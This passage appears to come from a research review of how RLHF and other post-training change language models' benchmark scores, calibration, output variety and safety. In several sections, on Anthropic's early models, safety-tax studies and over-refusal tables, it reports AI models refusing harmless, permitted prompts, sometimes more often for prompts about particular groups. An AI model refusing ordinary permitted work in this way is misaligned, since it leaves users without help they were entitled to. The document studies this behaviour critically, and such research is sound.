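The token limit determined one of the LiveFact results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. When Xu and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, it and similar models ran out of tokens and scored near zero. With 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-120b averaged 72.1, within half a point of the best model in the study.

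None of the experiments follows all of these rules. OpenAI's exam test of GPT-4 comes close, because it gave both versions of the model the same kind of examples and only required them to choose a letter. It found almost no overall change. This result deserves more weight than the large gaps reported in either direction, though it covers only one model and one type of question.

### Training on checkable answers

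Much of a reasoning model's post-training uses verifiable rewards, such as credit for a correct final answer in mathematics. Benchmarks score the same things, so this training can raise scores a lot, and the gain can hide a loss from preference training.

Developers have also moved reasoning practice into pretraining. Yandex ended its model's pretraining with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and tool-use material. Without examples in the prompt, the base model solved 96.7% of the problems in AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, at least once in 32 attempts. GPT-3, by contrast, often failed even to respond to a question with an answer. A base model today may already have learned much of what post-training used to teach, so comparing it with its instruct version reveals less about RLHF than it did in 2022.

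Reinforcement learning might still improve reasoning at the expense of factual knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* tests this partly with MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on the meaning of medical codes. When asked directly, the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. The researchers then told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes, from the chapter down to the specific procedure, before answering. DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7%, while R1 rose only to 79.2%. The instruct model evidently had much of the knowledge but did not search for it well.

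Released models like these differ in more than one stage of training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3 8B Instruct. They trained it on rare facts that it had probably never seen in pretraining, then tested it on other facts that were common in pretraining text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised recall of these facts from zero to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% for supervised fine-tuning on the same material.

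Most of the benefit came from training the model on answers generated by its current version. When the researchers generated answers once and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, recall reached 2.4%. When they used the same method but generated new answers throughout training, recall reached 9.6%, almost as high as with full reinforcement learning.

The model gained a modest ten percentage points on deliberately difficult questions. The test included none of the training facts or the types of relation they involved, so the model must have become better at retrieving what it already stored. This supports the view that some "forgetting" is a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. It is also unlikely, given this result, that InstructGPT's losses were an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning, since the outcome depends on what the reward favors and which answers the model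 generates during training.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models in the tests without examples, an effect called a negative alignment tax. Some alignment researchers hope to find more safety methods that improve performance. Commercial pressure pushes developers toward more capable models whatever the risks, so such methods would spread on their own, whereas a method that lowers performance will spread only if developers are unusually responsible or the law compels them.

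Supporters of this idea point to RLHF as an early and imperfect example. It made leading models less toxic, and companies adopted it largely because it also made the models more useful. They argue that researchers should look for other techniques in which the safety property itself improves performance. One suggestion is to build systems that model other people's interests, since the same skill would help the systems cooperate.

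Critics reply that "useful" and "aligned" partly measure the same thing here. A base model that ignores a request is neither, so training it to follow requests improves both by definition. In a real alignment tax, the base model would sometimes do brilliant work if prompted in just the right way, while the aligned model would reliably do mediocre work. Anthropic's results partly support the critics, because the RLHF models lost their advantage once the prompt contained examples. The best answer to the critics is that few customers write worked examples, so an ability that appears only under expert prompting is of little use to most of them. That is a good argument about products, but it does not establish that alignment makes a model more capable.

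A second criticism is that RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so gains from helpfulness training could hide losses from harmlessness training when the model is compared with its base model. The right baseline would be a model trained in the same way for helpfulness alone, which Anthropic also built. Even when an aligned model's scores go up, it still carries a tax in the economic sense if the developer could have gained more performance by spending the same money on capability alone.

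The most serious objection is that RLHF trains a model to avoid behavior that raters recognize as bad, which may leave other faults in place and make them harder to notice. Higher benchmark scores would then help to spread a method that is less safe than it looks. The experiments on GPT-2 give this worry some basis, since DPO made toxic text rarer but left the neurons that promote it intact.

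## Losses in calibration and variety that accuracy scores miss

GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF, but post-training made the model's confidence a much worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy scores count only how many answers are correct, so they miss this loss. They also miss the drop in variety when a model answers the same prompt many times.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

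A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are right, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 65 right. The first gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are right. The second gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first is calibrated, because the second gets just 70% of its 90%-confidence answers right.

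The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The first model's error is zero. The second's is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. The result depends on where researchers set the boundaries between groups. A model that assigned 65% confidence to every answer would also have zero error here, although its confidence wouldn't help identify the mistakes.

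OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU by comparing the probabilities it gave to options A to D with how often those options were correct. The base model was "highly calibrated", while the post-trained model was significantly less so. Developers have since stopped publishing such results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

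Researchers can still test open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured accuracy and calibration error on MMLU for six pairs of base and instruct models. They tested the instruct models both with the base models' plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally see. The instruct models' accuracy figures come from the chat format.

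| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Error, base | Error, instruct, plain | Error, instruct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
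| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, training added 0.131 to the calibration error and the chat format added another 0.027, so format accounts for only a small part of the loss. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF. RLHF plausibly contributed, since Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models tend to favor confident responses whether or not they are correct.

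The instruct models in chat format were still worse calibrated than the base models when researchers asked them directly how sure they were. They were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. A user can therefore get a more realistic estimate by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking whether it is correct.

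Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors in written answers, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, partly because they were confident more often, including when they were right. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the instruct models. In a calibrated model, it would be at most 5%.

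Accuracy also fell here, by 8 to 11 points, unlike on MMLU, and prompt format mattered more. When Huang and colleagues gave three instruct models the base models' plain prompt, about half of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral 7B, a third for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the overconfidence, but these counts support that only for Mistral.

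They attribute the overconfidence partly to DPO's training objective, which always improves a little when the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. A model that lacks the relevant fact can still widen the gap by becoming more certain. An instruct version of Mistral 7B that began with 1,615 confident errors made 2,409 after eight passes through the DPO data, compared with 1,559 when the researchers capped the gap. After one pass, however, it made only 1,630, and the cap removed just 2.4% of them. The ever-widening gap therefore explains the harm from excessive DPO better than it explains the overconfidence the model already had.

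### How a slight preference crowds out other answers

Take a prompt with ten equally good answers, such as a request for a joke, and suppose the model initially gives each a probability of 10%. Raters slightly prefer one of them, so its reward is 0.1 higher than the others'. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose it over any single rival about 52.5% of the time. At the RLHF optimum, the favorite's probability becomes

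exp(0.1/β) / [exp(0.1/β) + 9]

| β | Probability of the favorite | Probability of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8.5% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 6.1% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.6% |

If the raters chose among all ten answers by the same formula, they would pick the favorite 10.9% of the time. With β = 1, the fully optimized model would match that spread of opinion. With β = 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, it would give the favorite almost every time, though real training usually stops before that point.

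A model trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate ten equally common answers scores best by keeping each at 10%, so this training doesn't create the same pressure to narrow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only a counteracting term that developers have to tune. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that a common answer gets less reward than an equally good rare one. An answer with 10% more reward than the others would then end up only about 10% more likely.

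### Better generalization, less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. For instruction following, they used models another team had trained. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

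The RLHF model produced better outputs than the fine-tuned model on both summarization and instruction following, including on kinds of input that the models had not seen in training. Its advantage was clearest on instructions with several steps. When the models moved from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, both lost about the same amount of quality, though the RLHF model was still better overall.

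To measure variety, the researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in their word sequences and in their general meaning, as measured by a model that compares sentences. A third measure, based on contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF, which suggests a house style regardless of input.

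According to the formula for the optimum, raising the KL penalty should have preserved variety, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiments it lowered both variety and quality. The ten-answer calculation therefore describes a pressure rather than the outcome of a real training run. Kirk and colleagues leave open why RLHF reduces variety so much.

The loss of variety may also occur only on some tasks. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures were designed for short texts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) later compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO, DPO and two other preference methods on the same LLaMA model. Their average variety across three measures was similar, though the measure based on sentence meaning showed some differences.

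Users noticed the narrowing in creative work early. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the common complaint that ChatGPT could produce only a handful of jokes, and the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry.

### When every sample agrees

A popular way to detect a model's mistakes is to ask the same question several times, since a model that gives conflicting answers is probably guessing. This works when the share of samples with a given meaning is a good guide to the chance that that answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly always calibrated in this sense when they answered immediately, but many instruct models were not. Base models also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before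 answering, so post-training is not the only cause.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers to the same question all agree. Liu uses "alignment tax" to mean a loss in the ability to estimate uncertainty, not in benchmark performance. For each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, Liu drew ten answers from the base version of Qwen3 14B and ten from the instruct version, then grouped similar answers. All ten fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

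To see why this disables the method, suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Semantic entropy, a standard measure of disagreement, is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

When all ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. On those questions, the method therefore cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

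Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 78% of the time in base models and 51% of the time in instruct models. Chance is 50%. When they resampled the instruct models' confident errors ten times, 68.4% came back as the same false answer.

Liu's 28.5% comes from the main test, which grouped answers by overlapping pairs of letters, not by meaning, so it counted two paraphrases as different if they shared too little wording. The percentage also depends heavily on answer length. In a smaller test with 50 questions, all ten answers fell into one group for 32% of questions when Liu limited them to 40 tokens, but for only 8% with a limit of 200. The percentage varies greatly between models too, and was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

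Qwen's developer has not released checkpoints from between the training stages, so Liu used two other families to find out which stage is responsible.

| Family and stage | All ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr: after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr: after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3: base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3: after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
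| Tulu 3: after DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause, but the evidence is thin because the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is five questions out of 200. By the average number of groups, supervised fine-tuning narrowed Zephyr's answers about as much as DPO did, and Tulu 3 regained some variety in its last stages. Preference training therefore does not have to make answers uniform, and nobody knows which stage made Qwen3's answers uniform.

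Within each answer, the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written still carry some information about uncertainty. On questions where all the samples agreed, these probabilities indicated less certainty for a wrong answer than for a correct one 60% of the time, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on. The figure reached 72% for grade-school mathematics problems.

### Predicting what people do

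A narrower model may also be a worse model of human behavior, because people do things that raters would not approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The players divided money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or repeatedly chose between cooperating with a partner and betraying them.

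For each decision, the model received the rules and the history of the game so far. The researchers read off the probabilities it gave to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", and calculated how well they correlated with what people chose. They excluded pairs of models if either model gave those words too little probability, or if neither predicted people's choices even moderately well.

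The base model won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. It won 75 to 4 in bargaining over money, 25 to 1 in price negotiation, 32 to 4 in the game about trust, and 81 to 13 in the repeated games of cooperation and coordination. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same format, whether plain text or chat, so format does not explain the result. In bargaining and price negotiation, they also won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do.

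The result reversed when the models had no history to learn from. In the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and trust games, post-trained models were more often the better predictors of people's choices. They also beat base models 57 to 14 on games that people played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In the one-time games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, and people's choices were also fairly close to it.

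Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model from describing what people do toward describing what they are supposed to do. Someone whom a seller has deceived three times may refuse a good offer out of spite, and raters are unlikely to reward spite in an assistant. The reversal is good evidence against general forgetting, which should have hurt the models in the simple games too, but it does not show whether RLHF or another part of post-training caused the change. The 235 comparisons are also not fully independent, because 97 involve Qwen models. All the models had open weights, and the people were playing against language models without knowing this for certain.

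### When narrower output is what users want

A person who asks about a drug dose wants the correct one every time, not a sample of what people on the internet believe. In one of Liu's examples, all ten answers to the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds correctly said that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Most users see only one answer to each question, so they lose nothing if the other nine would have been the same. For an assistant used this way, Kirk and colleagues' results favor RLHF, because better answers to unfamiliar requests are worth more than variety that most users never see.

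The loss of variety matters when a task needs many different outputs. Kirk and colleagues give story writing, red teaming and any method that generates many answers and keeps the best as examples, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may suit these better. The loss also matters in simulations of a population, because a post-trained model may produce idealized voters or consumers. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for interactions over several rounds. Liu cites a prompting method that recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining.

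A model can give the same answer every time and still assign it a realistic probability, so wanting consistent answers doesn't justify accepting poor calibration. Poor calibration matters most when software uses a model's confidence to select which answers a person should check. If a company had used Qwen3 8B on Huang and colleagues' questions and reviewed only answers with a confidence below 95%, about one in 40 of the base model's unreviewed answers would have been wrong, compared with one in four of the instruct model's.

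## Whether suppressing offensive output is what lowers the scores

Post-training makes offensive output rarer, and it can also reduce benchmark scores, calibration and variety. A popular argument connects these effects:

1. Aligned models score lower than their base models.
2. The difference is lost ability.
3. Training against offensive output caused the loss.
4. Therefore, making models inoffensive makes them less capable.

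RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several tests, but Anthropic's larger RLHF models matched or beat their base versions, and GPT-4's exam average hardly changed. Lower scores only partly reflect lost ability, because answer formats and grading account for much of the measured gap. The conclusion also depends on the premise that suppressing offensive output causes the drop, which people seldom examine. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and write in a certain style, and any of these could lower a score.

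A developer could test whether suppressing offensive output lowers the scores by post-training the same base model twice with the same methods, once with the data that discourages offensive output and once with ordinary examples in its place. The second run needs the replacement examples because a model can get worse simply from having less text, as it does when developers filter pretraining data. The developer would repeat each run several times and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

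The removed data would also have to concern only offensive speech. Safety datasets often mix requests for racist jokes with requests for help with theft or weapons, which have nothing to do with political correctness. Several experiments come close to this design, but none isolates offensive speech in a full post-training pipeline.

### The same training with and without safety data

The closest test of this is in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a broad mix of examples, then repeated the training without the safety examples. The table shows some of the scores.

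| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |

If the safety examples had made the model less capable, removing them should have raised its scores. Across the 11 tests other than safety, the model averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. The small advantage may come from having more training data of any kind. The gap is larger in the developers' overall averages, 60.1 and 58.0, because they include the safety score. The overall average varied by 0.3 points across five runs that differed only in random seed.

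This is good evidence against the third premise, but it covers only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The safety data also covered much more than offensive speech, including dangerous requests, requests that were incomplete or impossible to answer, and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which helped to prevent over-refusal. Less balanced data might have lowered benchmark scores more. The version trained without safety data still scored 74.7 for safety, perhaps because GPT-4o, which is safety-trained, wrote many of the answers in the remaining training data.

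### Training for helpfulness alone

Anthropic made a similar comparison with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only models far easier to provoke into harmful responses, while the models trained for both goals were still very helpful.

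These are judgments of conversations and don't measure ability. Anthropic's main benchmark results leave out the helpful-only models, so we can't tell from them how much the harmlessness data lowered scores.

The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model that Anthropic trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found more helpful, and one trained only on helpfulness comparisons did equally badly at predicting which answers people found less harmful. Larger reward models handled the conflict better. When Anthropic gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

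Some early RLHF models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers who trained them concluded that they had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A reply such as "I can't answer that" gets a good harmlessness score on almost any hostile prompt, so a model learns it quickly. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

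*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with Anthropic's public data. The study applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to three older base models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using either the helpfulness data alone or the full dataset. It tested the models on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The helpful-only models refused about 0.1% of the harmless prompts, while the models trained on the full data refused 16 to 34%. The models trained on the full data also refused 44 to 63% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 0 to 1.4% for the helpful-only models.

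The preference data may explain part of the drop in scores. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 12% were acceptable answers that declined the request or explained the problem. Another 44% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. The remaining 44% were harmless because the model had done nothing useful, such as repeating the question or writing nonsense.

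A model trained on these comparisons can therefore learn that failing is a good way to respond. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 5.4 points on general benchmarks when Kim, Lian and colleagues retrained it on the harmlessness comparisons. If so, poor examples caused the drop, and better examples of polite refusals might have made it smaller. The hostile prompts covered theft, drugs and privacy as well as racist and offensive language, so neither experiment isolates the effect of political correctness.

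### The safety tax in reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the chain of thought was always "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the chain of thought came from a different model that had reasoned at length before refusing. The reasoning score is an average over mathematics and science tests.

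| Version | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the safety tax and suggest it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, defining the safety tax to mean that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

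Another explanation is that DirectRefusal taught the model to cut its reasoning short. All 1,000 examples contained the same six-word chain of thought, and the researchers trained the model on them five times. A model that reasons this briefly about a mathematics problem will do badly, whatever it has learned about harmful requests.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the smaller s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, which lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model restate the refusals in its own words and trained a fresh copy on the restated versions. This copy scored 48.7% on reasoning and 96.3% on safety, compared with a safety score of 99.5% for the model trained on the original wording.

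Both copies learned to refuse the same requests, so about three-quarters of the loss came from the way the examples were written. Restating probably also made the chains of thought longer and more varied, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Restating helped much less with STAR-1, a more carefully written dataset, where it recovered 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

The method of training matters too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal but restricted how much the weights could change. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

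W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here α is a scaling constant, and B and A are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is r. With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix contains 16 million numbers, but B and A together contain only 8,000.

This tiny LoRA update made three reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. Models can therefore learn to refuse harmful requests without the extensive changes that damaged reasoning. But LoRA protected a model's ability to follow instructions much less well than its reasoning, so the result may not extend to ordinary chatbots.

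More recent methods have nearly eliminated the average drop in scores. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer prompts in its own words. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given a hint to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, then supplies target probabilities for each token of the answer. The model learns to match these without the hint, so training barely changes it where its probabilities already agree with the copy's.

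Across five models, this training reduced the average share of harmful answers from 54% to 12%, while the average reasoning score fell from 68.3% to 67.9%. Training the same models on SafeChain lowered the average reasoning score to 63.8%. Individual models varied. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 3.7 points, while an 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.5.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning instead and corrected each training step. Let s be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, the method replaces s with

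s − [(s · r) / |r|²] × r

Suppose a model has only two weights, with s = (3, −2) and r = (0, 1). Then s · r = −2, and the corrected change is (3, 0). The correction keeps the safety update's first component, which doesn't affect reasoning, and removes the second, which would make reasoning worse.

The average score for mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in a 14-billion-parameter one. The training included mathematics and programming problems, which weakens this evidence because practice on them could hide a loss. Even with that practice, the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by six points. Still, this study and the one by Fu and colleagues contradict the claim that safety training must noticeably reduce general performance. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that reinforcement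 learning improved safety and reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning damaged reasoning.

None of these studies separates offensive speech from dangerous requests. One user in DirectRefusal asks the model to "say something bad", while one in SafeChain asks for classified information about FBI investigations. Huang and colleagues also asked models for the Spanish equivalent of the F-word. The original reasoning model found it, the SafeChain version wrongly said there was no direct equivalent beginning with F, and the DirectRefusal version declined to answer. Huang and colleagues treat the question as harmful, but it could also be an ordinary translation request.

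Experiments that targeted toxic text alone used small models. When Li, Chen and colleagues used DPO to make OLMo-1B less toxic, its prediction error on ordinary web text rose only slightly. They did not test DPO on an equal number of comparisons about another subject, so the increase may come from the retraining itself rather than from suppressing offensive text.

### Unicorns and uncensored models

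The best-known anecdote supporting the popular argument comes from Sébastien Bubeck, who led a Microsoft Research team that tested GPT-4 before its release. He repeatedly asked the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. In a 2023 talk, Bubeck said that the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model, then got worse once the company began training it for safety.

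Bubeck gave the same request to successive versions of one model, which is better than comparing unrelated models. But no version received the same additional training without the safety data, so other changes made in the same period could be responsible. A few drawings judged by eye are also weak evidence, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4's safety training covered advice on crime as well as offensive language.

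Forgetting could explain the decline in the unicorn drawings equally well if few of the later training prompts asked for drawings in code. Training on a topic unrelated to offensive output, such as restaurant recommendations, might have had the same effect.

Supporters of "uncensored" models make a related claim. Hobbyists make these models by removing refusals from the fine-tuning data or by editing a finished model's weights so that it stops refusing. When an uncensored version outscores the official one, the reason may be different data, additional training, a different prompt format, or just that it attempts questions the official model refuses.

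The version of Tulu 3 trained without safety data is a more controlled example of an uncensored model, since it had the same base model and the same other training examples as the standard version. It was much less safe and, on average, no more capable.

### Refusals that count as wrong answers

A model can lose points without losing any ability if it refuses questions it could answer. Suppose it knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test but refuses 5% of them at random. Its score is

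0.80 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76

A model that could answer 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly might refuse five of the 100 after RLHF, including four it would have answered correctly. Its score would fall by four points, as much as many reported alignment taxes, though its ability to answer the questions had not changed. A researcher who counted refusals separately would see this, because the model would still answer 76 of the 95 questions it attempted correctly, or 80%.

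In practice, refusals aren't random. If the model refused only questions it would have got wrong, its score would stay at 80%, and if it refused only questions it would have got right, the score would fall to 75%. Refusals affect the score only when the model writes its own answer, because a test that compares the probabilities of options A to D gives it no way to refuse.

Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal in open reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers). The table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts in three test sets and how often they responded safely to harmful ones.

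| Safety training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 94.3% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

Models can refuse fewer harmless prompts with little or no loss of safety. STAR-1 refused fewer harmless prompts than R1-Act and was also safer. Adding harmless prompts to SAVeR²'s training cut its average over-refusal rate by more than half and lowered its safety score by only three points.

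*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) varied the share of unsafe prompts in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Of the five mixtures tested, only the one with 25% unsafe prompts kept the model safe and useful with over-refusal below 10%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, because they were measured on prompts chosen to look suspicious. Grade-school mathematics problems rarely look suspicious, although some MMLU questions on virology or computer security might. Over-refusal therefore probably doesn't explain most of the mathematics losses in *Safety Tax*, unless DirectRefusal taught the model to refuse almost anything, which the accuracy scores alone can't rule out.

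Models can also refuse prompts about some groups more often than others. After training on Anthropic's full dataset, the GPT-2 model that Chehbouni and colleagues tested refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Hostile prompts in the dataset often name minorities, so the model may have picked up the same bias as the toxicity classifiers. In this case, training against offensive output did make the model less useful for questions about the people the training was supposed to protect.

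### Side effects of training for style

Training unrelated to safety can also change how a model handles sensitive subjects. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples of a shorter, plainer style of Korean. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then measured two things the training had not targeted.

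One was how the model handled questions about social groups when the text didn't contain enough information to answer. The correct response is "unknown", but the original model picked a person or group 18.6% of the time. The share of all responses that express a stereotype is

share of questions answered × share of those answers that are stereotyped

In the first of three training runs, the share of questions answered rose to 19.9%, and stereotyped responses rose by 1.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the rise in stereotyped responses came from the model answering more often, not from it choosing the stereotype more often when it answered. The other two runs had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But when Han trained the model on longer, unedited answers to the same prompts, it answered less often than the original model. The average difference between the two kinds of training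 was 2.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other measurement was how often the model's financial advice included warnings that Korean investment rules call for, such as the risk of losing the money invested. The original model included them in 27.6% of the cases where they applied, compared with 6.1% after style training. In a before-and-after test, the model would appear to have forgotten the rules.

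To check, Han told both versions how long their answers should be. At 200 characters or fewer, there was no clear difference between them, and at 400 or more, the gap was only three to five points. Most of the missing warnings had therefore disappeared because the answers were shorter. (Han could not confirm afterwards which version had produced each set of financial answers, so these figures are less certain than the others.)
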